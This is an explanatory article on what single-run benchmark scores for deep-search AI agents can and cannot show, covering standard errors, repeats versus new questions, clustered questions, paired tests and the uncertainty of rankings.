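# Single-run evaluation of deep-search AI systems: what one run per question can and cannot show

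## What a deep-search score measures

A deep-search system is an AI agent that answers hard questions by searching and reading the web over many steps. It consists of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and software that connects the model to search tools. Researchers compare these systems by giving them all the same set of questions, called a benchmark, and counting the correct answers. Often each system attempts each question only once. The results are scores such as "system A 35%, system B 30%", and what a reader can conclude from them depends on how they were produced.

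### One question, from query to mark

Here is an invented example of a deep-search question: "A footbridge designed by a former schoolteacher closed within five years of opening, and a local newspaper later took its name from the bridge. In what year did it open?" Probably no single page answers this. Many bridges closed early and a fair number of engineers once taught, but only one bridge fits every clue. Writers of such questions usually work backwards from the answer. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do this systematically to write training questions for their own search models. They fix the answer first, then pick clues so that any two still fit more than one answer but all of them together fit only one.

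Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the work of a deep-search system to three actions, which are searching, opening a page and stopping. For the footbridge, the model might begin with the query "footbridge closed engineer former schoolteacher". The search backend, the search engine or search API behind the system, returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a few lines of text. None of them fits, so the model tries newspapers named after bridges and finds two candidates. It opens a local-history page about one of them, reads that the engineer had trained as a surveyor, and drops that candidate. A page about the other bridge mentions a schoolteacher and the year 1887. The model confirms with one more search that this bridge closed in 1891, then stops and answers "1887".

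Real attempts tend to be longer. An agent that Yu and colleagues built on the open model MiroThinker-30B took about 47 steps per question on BrowseComp, the best-known benchmark of this kind.

The model runs inside a harness, the program that supplies the prompts and tools, manages the model's memory (for instance, by summarising or discarding old pages when the text grows too long) and decides when an attempt must end. The AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. In *Bathys*, Chen and colleagues add that changes to the search tools, prompts, stopping rules or retry policy can move the score a great deal even when the model stays the same. They therefore treat a score as a measurement of the whole combination under a stated procedure. "System A" in a table should always be read as that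 combination, run under that procedure.

The last step is grading, in which a person, rule or language model decides whether "1887" is correct. On short questions, the grader checks whether the answer agrees with the answer key. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), for example, prints a grading prompt with instructions for a language model to extract the final answer, compare it with the reference answer and output yes or no, without trying to solve the problem itself. If the key has the wrong year for the footbridge, a system that found the right one loses the point.

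A run is one complete attempt by one system at one question, or one such attempt at every question in a benchmark. The single-run score is the share of questions the system answered correctly when it attempted each once. Papers often call it pass@1.

For *K-BrowseComp*, for example, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about Korean subjects and ran every model in the same harness, with Perplexity Search as the backend and at most ten searches per question. Each model had one attempt at each question, and a smaller language model extracted the answers and matched them against the key. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 137 of the 300 questions correctly, a score of 45.67%. The larger Bathys model's headline score of 80.49% on BrowseComp comes from a more complex procedure, in which the model reviews its own first attempt and tries again if that attempt fails the review.

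Evaluations rely on one attempt per question largely because of cost. Chen and colleagues spent about $2,000 to run Claude Opus 4 once on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus with a basic search tool, and about $400 to run GPT-5. Cost also limits how many questions researchers use. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) uses only 120 of BrowseComp's questions because the full set is too expensive for many academic laboratories, and half of those 120 are for developing the system rather than testing it.

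### Short answers and whole reports

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions. Human writers made them hard to solve but with short, easily checked answers, and confirmed that the models of the time, including an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, failed on them. Models have since improved, and *Bathys*, by Chen and colleagues, lists several scores between 83% and 85%.

Other benchmarks ask for a whole report, which has no answer key to grade it against. Yu and colleagues reserve "deep research" for this work and "deep search" for finding a specific fact, but usage is loose, and *BrowseComp-Plus* applies "deep research" to systems that answer short questions. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) set 100 tasks, some of which ask for developments up to the date of the test, so a good answer changes over time. They first had a language model give each report a single overall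 rating, but it agreed with human judges less than 60% of the time. They then used more structured methods, such as checklists of specific points and counts of concrete errors, and averaged the results from two different models.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, applies about 39 weighted criteria to each report. A score of 70% means that the reports earned 70% of the available weight on average, not that the system answered 70% of the questions correctly, so it is not comparable to a BrowseComp score. Most of the single-run scores discussed here are for short-answer questions, where "correct" has a fairly plain meaning.

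### What could have been different

A deep-search score depends on the questions, the run, the state of the web and tools at the time, and the grading, any of which could have turned out differently.

A deep-search score depends on which questions the benchmark includes. GPT-5.5 has a reported score of 84.4% on BrowseComp and scored 45.67% on K-BrowseComp, almost 39 points lower. The harness and the search limit may also have differed, so the questions may not explain the whole gap. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) isolates the effect better because it compares how the same models rank on different research tasks. It uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average across all pairs of tasks was 0.32, and a tenth of the pairs had a negative tau, so a model that leads on one task may well trail on another.

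The same question could produce a different result on a second run, because language models normally choose their words partly by chance. Another attempt at the footbridge question might start with a different query and never find the right newspaper. Anthropic notes that an agent may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, and may fail a task that it passed in the previous run. Turning down the randomness does not fully remove this variation. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), a comparison of AI search products, set the randomness control to zero wherever the product allowed it, but still lists varying outputs, with only one collected per query, among its limitations.

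A score also depends on the snapshot, which is the state of the model version, tools, search index and web pages at the time of a run. The local-history page might be offline that afternoon, or the search engine might rank it thirtieth. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations in AI search, notes that the same prompt may return different sources at different times because the tools query the live web. Websites also block automated visitors, which spoiled 392 of the 4,666 steps that Yu and colleagues recorded on BrowseComp. Some researchers avoid the live web by using a frozen corpus, a fixed collection of saved documents. Chen and colleagues write in *BrowseComp-Plus* that an evaluation on the live web compares complete systems "at a given time".

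(A change of harness is a different matter. It makes a different system, where a change of snapshot gives the same system different material to work with. In practice the line blurs, because a company can update its search tool without telling anyone.)

Finally, a score depends on the grading. Suppose the footbridge opened to walkers in 1887 and had its official ceremony in 1888. One grader might accept either year and another might not. Chen and colleagues removed 13 questions from their version of BrowseComp because of ambiguities like this. One asked for the username of a story's author, but the story credited three usernames and the answer key listed only one. Grading can also vary when the question is sound. When *DRACO*'s grader scored the same reports five times, the averages varied by only a few tenths of a point. Using a different grading model changed the scores but not the order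 of the systems. The "±0.3" beside a DRACO score describes how much the score varies when the same reports are regraded, not how much it would vary with a fresh set of reports.

### Four claims from one table

Suppose now that the table covers 100 questions, with 35% for system A and 30% for system B. A reader might take it to support any of the following, each reaching further than the one before:

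1. In the recorded runs, the grader marked 35 of A's answers correct and 30 of B's.
2. If both systems attempted these same questions again, A would tend to come out ahead again.
3. A does better than B on questions of this kind, including questions that are not in the benchmark.
4. A is the better system for people who need hard things looked up.

The claim about the recorded runs is descriptive. It covers only what happened in those runs, not other runs, questions or dates, so an accurate record is enough to establish it. The other three claims need evidence from outside the table, and the discussion below considers what that evidence would have to be.

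Descriptive results can be informative even when they don't generalize. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) calls its findings descriptive, with limited generalizability and no identified cause, partly because the exact models and settings behind its records are incompletely known. Still, in many of the recorded failures, the document that the system needed had appeared in its search results, sometimes near the top, and the system never tried to open it. The records don't establish how often this would happen in future runs. Descriptive results also give little basis for ranking systems. In *K-BrowseComp*, GLM-5.1 answered 92 questions correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 90, but that difference doesn't establish that GLM-5.1 is the better searcher. Lee and colleagues warn that their scores may mix the model's ability with the coverage of the search tool and the details of the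 procedure.

The claim about running the same questions again is ambiguous because it leaves out the timing. A repeat on the same afternoon changes little except the run, while one six months later also brings a new snapshot, so A's lead might hold in the first case but not the second. Anyone who makes this claim should say which repeat they mean.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they have to allow for the choice of questions. As NIST notes in its announcement, *New Report*, two systems can therefore differ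 significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

For deep search, it is also hard to define the wider universe of questions that a benchmark's questions represent. BrowseComp kept only questions that the models of early 2025 could not answer, so "similar questions" must mean questions that would have passed the same filter. It is not obvious that anyone outside a laboratory asks such questions.

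The remaining claim is about general use, which is what most readers of a results table want to know about. *DRACO* comes closer to measuring it than most benchmarks, since its tasks began as real requests to Perplexity's own research product. Perplexity sampled 1,000 difficult requests, all in English and from September and October 2025, and judged difficulty by signs that the user was unhappy with the response. Language models then rewrote, broadened and filtered the requests, leaving 100 tasks. Perplexity's own system came first, but that need not mean that the benchmark favours it. The company sent tasks back for revision whenever its system scored above 90% on them, which if anything put that system at a disadvantage. Still, the 100 tasks differ from what an ordinary user types in, and an accuracy score leaves out speed and price, which users also care about.

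## What one attempt per question can estimate

System B in the example table answered 30 of 100 questions correctly, with one attempt at each. Given a few assumptions, a single run is enough to estimate how close that 30% is likely to be to B's accuracy on questions of this kind in general, which NIST calls generalized accuracy.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of questions that nobody has seen. Each question has a mean, which is the average score the system would get over endless attempts at it. When graders mark answers right (1) or wrong (0), the mean is simply the system's probability of success. The result of any one attempt is then

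score = question mean + run noise

If B has a 70% chance of answering the footbridge question correctly, its mean score on that question is 0.7. The run noise is +0.3 when an attempt is correct and scores 1, and −0.7 when it is wrong and scores 0. Over many attempts, the noise averages out to zero.

B's overall score could therefore have come out differently for two reasons: the benchmark might have contained easier or harder questions, and the attempts might have gone better or worse. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In Miller's model the two variances add, and averaging over n independent questions divides the sum by n:

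variance of the average score = (variance of question means + average run variance) / n

The standard error is the square root of this.

One run per question can't separate the variance of the question means from the run variance, but the standard error depends only on their sum. Let p be the probability of success on a question and m the average of p over the whole population. The variance of the question means is the average of p² minus m². With right-or-wrong marks, the run variance on a single question is p(1 − p), or p − p², so its average is m minus the average of p². Adding the two variances cancels the average of p² and leaves m − m², or m(1 − m). The standard error for n questions is then √(m(1 − m)/n), which an evaluator can estimate by using the observed score for m.

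For B, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.046, or about 4.6 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 21.0% to 39.0%. The Wilson interval, which is better for proportions, runs from about 22% to 40%. It contains every true accuracy for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors. GPT-5.5's 137 correct answers out of 300 on K-BrowseComp give a standard error of 2.9 points and a Wilson interval of about 40% to 51%.

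For generalized accuracy, an error bar computed from one run per question already includes run noise, even though nobody measured that noise separately. Suppose system A always succeeds on 30% of the questions in the population and always fails on the rest, so it has no run noise. System B has a 30% chance of success on every question, so all the variation in its scores is run noise. Both have a standard error of 4.6 points on 100 questions. Any run noise is already part of the variation among the 0/1 scores, so adding it again would count it twice. NIST also treats the ordinary interval as valid for generalized accuracy.

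The calculation assumes that run noise is independent from one question to the next. An outage at the search backend would break this assumption by lowering many marks at once, and other features of that day's snapshot might break it too. The 4.6 points do not include such shared errors. They also don't measure whether the questions were a good sample, and BrowseComp's writers filtered for difficulty rather than drawing questions at random from any population.

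### New questions beat repeats

Suppose an evaluator can afford 400 attempts. They could go to 100 questions four times each or to 400 questions once each. Miller works through a case in which the probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of the question means is then 1/12 and the average run variance is 1/6, so there is twice as much run noise as variation between questions. If repeats were ever going to be the better purchase, this looks like a promising case for them. The formula gives these results:

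| Design | Attempts | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, once each | 100 | 0.00250 | 5.0 points |
| 100 questions, four times each | 400 | 0.00125 | 3.5 points |
| 100 questions, endless repeats | unlimited | 0.00083 | 2.9 points |
| 400 questions, once each | 400 | 0.00063 | 2.5 points |

Running the same 100 questions four times each halves the variance of the average score compared with running them once. Using those 400 attempts on 400 different questions cuts it to a quarter. Even unlimited repeats of the original 100 questions would leave more variance than that, because repeats don't reduce the variance that comes from which questions are in the benchmark.

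The advantage doesn't depend on Miller's numbers. With a fixed total of attempts, the variance is

variance of question means / number of questions + average run variance / total attempts

The second term is the same however the evaluator divides the attempts among questions, but the first shrinks with every extra question. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives the same formula for agents that write software, replacing questions with variants, which are versions of a coding task that differ in form but not in meaning. The most efficient design there is to run the agent once on each new variant. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, likewise advise evaluators of search agents to add questions until the benchmark has none left, and only then to repeat them. In their example, where results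 vary a lot between questions and only a little between runs, 100 questions with four attempts each have a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 attempts each.

People who test search engines learned much the same lesson before language models. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Sanderson and Zobel, among others, showing that covering more topics can improve comparisons for the same judging effort.

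One run per question is often a sensible use of a limited budget, even apart from its lower cost. A laboratory that can pay for 360 attempts at BrowseComp, for example, should normally try 360 questions once rather than 120 questions three times.

Repeated runs add more when a system's results vary more from one run to the next. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats could therefore narrow the interval around a score by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. In Miller's evenly spread case, the limit would be 42%. Zhou and colleagues used a low randomness setting and tasks without tools, and they warn that agents using tools need separate study, so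 their percentages may not carry over to deep search.

There is a fair objection to all this, which is that good questions cost money. The argument for new questions treats them as free apart from the attempt itself. Zhou and colleagues include the cost of writing them and find that the best number of attempts per question is

√[(average run variance / variance of question means) × (cost of a question / cost of an attempt)]

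On Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, repeats become worthwhile once creating a question costs more than running about 3.5 attempts. A deep-search question might well cost more than that to create. Running Claude Opus 4 on BrowseComp-Plus cost about $2.40 per question. If a new question cost $50 to write and check (an invented figure), the formula would give two or three attempts with Zhou and colleagues' measured variances, and about six in Miller's case. This matters to people who write benchmarks, but anyone using only part of an existing benchmark can add questions without paying to write them.

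Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness to make every run give the same answer, and uses true-or-false questions to show why. A model with no randomness always gives its likelier answer, so it always succeeds where its chance was above one half and always fails elsewhere. If the probabilities of success are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the run variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance of the question means rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, so the single-run score is no more precise, and repeats can no longer improve it. In another of Miller's examples, the change also moves the average score from 67% to 75%, because the evaluator is measuring different behaviour.

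### What a single attempt leaves unknown

Steady and Erratic could produce identical tables, with 30 ones and 70 zeros. No analysis of those marks alone can separate the variance of the question means from the run variance, because one mark per question cannot show how much the marks vary between runs. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a rough estimate of the split on their benchmark. They consider estimating the split a better reason to repeat runs than the modest gain in precision.

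An evaluator also cannot safely borrow the split from another benchmark. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions for agents that operate a scientific simulator. In one configuration, GPT-5.1 attempted each question four times and gave both right and wrong answers on 118 of them (59%). In the programming study, only about 20% of problems had mixed results, even though five attempts give more chances for a mixed result than four. The split can also differ between tasks with the same average score. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered individual questions about tables of data more consistently than individual logic questions, but their success varied more from one table question to the next.

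A single attempt also gives little information about any one question. If B found the right year for the footbridge, its chance of doing so may have been 95%, or it may have been 20% and B was lucky. The average over 100 questions can be fairly precise even when the individual marks depend heavily on chance.

Researchers use two measures of consistency with similar names, both averaged over the questions. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k because customers need the agent to succeed every time.

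To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs each question at least k times and looks at every possible group of k attempts. Pass^k is the share of groups in which every attempt succeeded, and pass@k is the share with at least one success. Suppose B gets the footbridge right in three of four attempts. Of the six possible pairs of attempts, three contain two successes, so pass^2 is 50%. All six contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. With one attempt per question, k can only be 1, and both measures equal the ordinary score.

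Three attempts make no difference for Steady, whose pass@3 and pass^3 are both 30%. For Erratic, pass@3 is 66% and pass^3 is just under 3%. A buyer who cares about reliability would consider them very different products, but a single-run score would not distinguish them.

A single-run score is not enough to calculate consistency, which also depends on how success rates vary between tasks. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). This calculation works for one task, or for a set of tasks that all have the same success rate. But an agent that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and never on the others passes all three trials on 75% of the tasks. In *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in software products, Kimi-K3 had an average score of 73.79% over three runs. With the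 same chance of success on every task, its pass^3 would have been about 40% and its pass@3 about 98%, but the measured values were 58.82% and 87.62%.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) show in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that the shortcut of putting an observed success rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k also gives a biased estimate of pass@k, even for a single question. They instead ran each programming problem 200 times and estimated pass@k from the number of successes.

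Pass@k also needs care when the task is search, because a right answer among several attempts may not help a user who can't tell which one it is. A programmer can test ten attempts to see which works, but someone who asks about the footbridge three times and gets 1887, 1891 and 1887 has no answer key to check them against.

### When only these questions matter

So far the target has been a population of similar questions. Sometimes the reader cares about the benchmark itself. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) gives several examples, among them reporting performance on a fixed, published benchmark and auditing a fixed collection of items. A repeat would use the same questions, so differences in difficulty are no longer a source of error. Only the run noise is left:

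variance of the average score = average run variance / total attempts

This is zero for Steady, which would get the same score on the same questions every time, and the full 4.6 points for Erratic. A single run can't show where a real system lies between them, but it does set an upper limit, because the average run variance can't exceed the sum of the two variances. An evaluator with one run can therefore use the ordinary interval as a cautious one for benchmark accuracy, provided the noise is independent across questions. NIST finds that such intervals are much wider than necessary.

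The advice about repeats reverses when the goal is to estimate performance on these exact questions. Adding new questions doesn't help, while adding repeats keeps reducing the standard error toward zero. In Miller's evenly spread case, the standard error for 100 questions is 4.1 points with one run, 2.0 with four and 1.0 with sixteen.

The right target depends on what the score is for. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts the fixed set of questions as the target where the questions matter in their own right, as in a driving test with published questions or a list of important unsolved problems. On most benchmarks, Wang argues, people want to know about the underlying ability, so the choice of questions has to count as a source of error. That seems right for deep search, since most readers look at BrowseComp scores to learn how well a system finds obscure facts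 in general, rather than whether it can answer those particular questions.

Some papers run a benchmark several times and report a "±" with the score. If that figure is the standard deviation of the scores across runs, it measures only run noise. Wang points out that rerunning the same questions can never reveal the error from the choice of questions. A perfectly consistent system would get ±0 even on a benchmark of ten questions.

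### Small benchmarks

The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped curve. The approximation is poor when there are few questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the interval on simulated benchmarks, where the true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did so even less often on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed marks, also did badly.

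The textbook method fails when a score is 0% or 100%. A system that fails all 20 questions in a benchmark has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 failures don't prove that it can never succeed. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 16%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval, which treats every accuracy as equally likely before updating on the results. The choice of method hardly matters for a middling score on 100 questions, as B's two intervals showed, but it matters much more for a new and very hard benchmark on which most systems score close to zero.

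Small benchmarks give imprecise estimates even with a better formula. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has 24 tasks and ran each once per condition, so a single task is worth about 4.2 percentage points. A score of 12 out of 24 has a Wilson interval of about 31% to 69%. The benchmark's documentation recommends using exact task counts to compare neighbouring results and states that its single runs don't estimate run-to-run variability. Splitting a large benchmark into subjects creates the same problem. If 300 questions are split evenly into ten subjects, each subject has only 30, and a score of 30% in one of them has a standard error of more than 8 percentage points.

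### Related questions and pooled answers

All of these formulas rely on the questions being independent. Suppose a benchmark has five questions about bridges whose answers are all on the same local-history website. The system may fail all five if the site blocks automated visitors, and may well get all five right if it doesn't. Five such results carry less information than five results on unrelated subjects, so the ordinary standard error will be too small.

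The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. For every pair of questions in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' differences from the average score and adds the product to the ordinary calculation. Pairs that succeed or fail together increase the standard error, and pairs where one succeeds and the other fails reduce it. In Miller's results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 times on another reading test.

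*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that ordinary 95% intervals can be much too narrow when many problems come from the same template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems generated from templates and recorded how much a model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. The intervals were about as wide in both cases, so the share that contained the right value fell from 99% to 51%.

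The design effect explains most of the increase. It is 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of questions from each source and ρ measures how alike the results from one source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In Qiu's experiment ρ was about 0.74, so ten variants per template gave a design effect of about 7.7, and 100 problems gave roughly as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Results from one source are often much less alike. For software tasks grouped by the project they came from, ρ was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave as much information as about 26 random ones.

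Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of clusters. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, resampling whole templates raised coverage to only 85%. With 40 software tasks all from one project, the same method gave intervals that never contained the right value, because data from a single source can't show how sources differ. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results on other questions or systems and widening the interval to match. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also gave unreliable intervals on small benchmarks, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters did well. Deep-search benchmarks rarely have an obvious equivalent of a template, but if the results file recorded the source page or website behind each question, readers could at least check for clusters.

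Repeated answers to one question are an extreme case of related results. If B attempts its 100 questions four times and gets 120 of the 400 attempts right, an analyst might treat these as 400 independent results and calculate a standard error of 2.3 points. That would be correct for Erratic, but Steady's three extra runs only repeat the first, so its standard error for new questions is still 4.6 points. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend this pooled formula for the standard error, although elsewhere in the same paper they give the correct variance and warn against pooling individual trials.

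In Zhou and colleagues' test on programming problems, with five runs per problem, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. For the same 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as it should have been, because it counted stable differences in difficulty between problems as variation between runs. To generalize to new questions, an evaluator should average the attempts at each question and then calculate the standard error from those averages, as Miller recommends. To estimate the score on the same fixed set, the evaluator should use only the variation between attempts at the same question.

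## Why rankings are less certain than scores

The scores of systems A and B, 35% and 30% on 100 questions, have standard errors of 4.8 and 4.6 percentage points. Anyone who wants to know which system is better needs the standard error of the gap between them. That is larger than either, because both scores may be off. If the two errors are unrelated, their variances add:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

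The standard error of the difference is 6.6 points, so the 95% interval around A's five-point lead runs from −8 to +18 points. A may be far better than B or noticeably worse.

### Comparing systems on the same questions

The formula above is for an unpaired comparison, which treats the two sets of marks as if they came from different questions. Usually both systems answered the same ones. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by subtracting B's mark from A's on each question, which gives 1, 0 or −1, and then finding the standard error of the average difference. As Miller shows, this amounts to

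√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two systems' marks. It is 0 if A's mark on a question is no guide to B's, and 1 if the two always match. With r = 0.5, the standard error of A's lead falls from 6.6 points to 4.7, and the interval runs from −4 to +14.

Pairing helps when the same questions are hard for both systems. A sample with unusually many hard questions then lowers both scores, so much of the effect cancels in the difference. Run noise doesn't cancel, because A's luck on a question is independent of B's. Two copies of Steady, which always succeeds on the same 30% of questions, would have r = 1. Pairing would gain nothing for two copies of Erratic, which has a 30% chance on every question, because their r would be 0.

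Readers often check whether two systems' intervals overlap, which is too strict a test of whether their scores differ. The ordinary intervals around scores like A's and B's stop overlapping only when the gap reaches about 18 points. A gap of about 13 points is enough for significance at the 5% level in an unpaired test, and about nine points is enough in a paired test with r = 0.5.

For right-or-wrong marks, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which uses only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. Suppose A had answered 40 of 100 questions correctly and B 30, with both right on 20. Then A alone was right on 20 questions and B alone on 10. If neither system were really better, each of these 30 questions would be like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20–10 in either direction, which is about 0.10. This ten-point lead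 would therefore miss the usual 5% threshold.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common approximation to this test. It computes (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the two counts, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For counts of 20 and 10, the statistic is 2.7 and p is again about 0.10.

The same ten-point lead can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the systems disagree. If A alone were right on 10 questions and B alone on none, p would be 0.002. If the counts were 45 and 35, p would be about 0.31. *PriorProof* (2026) compares its own measure of a proof's novelty with a language model on 76 test pairs. The model alone was right on 15 and the measure alone on 8, which gives the model a nine-point lead with a p of 0.21.

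None of these large p-values shows that two systems are equal. With a 20–10 split, A is still the better guess.

### How often the better system comes out ahead

Suppose system A's true success rate on questions of this kind is 35% and system B's is 30%. Across fresh sets of 100 questions, with one run per question, A's lead would average five points. That is 0.76 standard errors if the two systems' marks are independent and 1.07 if their correlation is 0.5. Under a normal approximation, counting a tie as half a win for each, B would rank first about 22% of the time in the first case and 14% in the second, despite being the weaker system.

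Even with the correlation of 0.5, A would be significantly ahead in only about 19% of such tables. In those, its lead would be at least nine points, nearly twice the true gap, so reporting only significant differences would exaggerate their size.

An evaluator can plan for this. The usual standard is to detect a real gap 80% of the time while testing at the 5% level, and the number of questions required is

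n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference on one question / gap²

The table shows the results of this formula and the earlier calculation for a weaker system with a true rate of 30%. In each pair, the first figure is for independent marks and the second is for marks with a correlation of 0.5.

| True rate of the better system | Chance it leads on 100 questions | Questions needed to detect the gap |
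|---|---|---|
| 32% | 62% / 67% | 8,400 / 4,200 |
| 35% | 78% / 86% | 1,370 / 690 |
| 40% | 93% / 98% | 350 / 180 |
| 50% | 99.8% / over 99.9% | 90 / 45 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. BrowseComp's 1,266 questions are enough to detect a five-point gap if the two systems' marks are correlated, but not quite enough if they are independent. No deep-search benchmark discussed so far is large enough to detect a two-point gap with one run per question.

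Repeated runs enter the formula through the variance, which Miller splits between questions and runs as for a single score:

variance of the difference = variance of the gap in question means + A's run variance / A's runs + B's run variance / B's runs

In Miller's example, each system's question means are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two systems' means have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference between them is then 1/12. (Miller gives 1/9, apparently an arithmetic slip, which raises the number of questions needed to detect a three-point gap without run noise from about 730 to 969.) If each system also has a run variance of 1/6, 100 questions run once each can detect a gap of 18 points. Four runs per question lower this to 11 points, and unlimited runs lower it to 8. With 400 runs spread over 400 different questions instead, it is 9.

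Running new questions is still a better use of the budget than repeating old ones, but the advantage is smaller when comparing two systems than when scoring one. In this example, run noise makes up two thirds of the variance of a single score and four fifths of the variance of the paired difference, because pairing cancels some of the variation between questions but none of the run noise. An evaluator who has used every available question therefore has more reason to repeat runs when comparing systems.

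### Ten systems and 45 pairs

A table of ten systems contains 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and a reader tested every pair at the 5% level, two or three pairs would look significantly different on average, and the chance of at least one false difference would be about 63%. Bonferroni's correction, the simplest remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 45 tests the threshold becomes 0.0011, so a gap with a standard error of 4.7 points must reach about 15 points to be significant. Holm's correction is slightly less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value, relaxes it a little for each one after that, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

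Tests like these can also produce an interval for a system's rank. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the method with five areas of the United States, ranked by how well children from poor families do later in life. Trenton came third. The method first computes intervals for the differences between Trenton and each of the other four areas, wide enough that all four contain the true differences with 95% confidence. One area was clearly better than Trenton and one clearly worse, but the intervals for the other two included zero. Trenton's true rank could therefore be anything from second to fourth.

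The same method applies to a benchmark. Suppose ten systems score 50, 46, 43, 41, 38, 35, 33, 30, 26 and 20 on 100 questions, and every difference has a standard error of five points. With Holm's correction for nine comparisons, the leader is significantly better than the bottom five systems, so its rank interval runs from first to fifth. The fifth-place system, with 38, is significantly better only than the last-place system, and no system is significantly better than it. Its rank interval therefore runs from first to ninth, even though the interval around its score, about 29% to 48%, looks fairly informative.

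The number of comparisons depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone interested in one system needs an interval only for that system's rank, which takes nine comparisons. Someone making claims about the whole order needs intervals for all the ranks that hold simultaneously. A buyer may only want the set of systems that could plausibly be the best. The R package *csranks* (2024) computes all three.

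Statisticians studied the uncertainty of rankings long before language models existed, because governments were publishing league tables of schools and hospitals. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) compared every pair of institutions in a sample of English schools and colleges. They found that about two thirds of the pairs could not be reliably told apart, even after adjusting for pupils' earlier results. They thought such rankings were useful for finding institutions at the extremes that deserved a closer look, but not as final judgments.

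Fertility clinics are an even closer parallel, since each treatment either succeeds or fails. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, estimated rank intervals for 52 British clinics whose live birth rates ranged from about 5% to 24%. One clinic ranked sixth from the top with a rate of 21.5%, but it had given only 82 treatments, and they could not confidently place it even in the top half. Ranks in the middle of the table could be uncertain even with many treatments. A clinic with 1,315 treatments ranked 25th from the bottom, with an interval from 15th to 36th. Its rate was known quite precisely, but too many other clinics had similar rates. A rank can be uncertain even when the score behind it is not, because it also depends on everyone else's score.

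Acting on an uncertain ranking can waste money. An experiment in the Seattle area helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods in the top third for estimated mobility. Mogstad and colleagues re-examined the experiment and found that these neighbourhoods were not statistically better than the rest, so the families may not have moved somewhere better.

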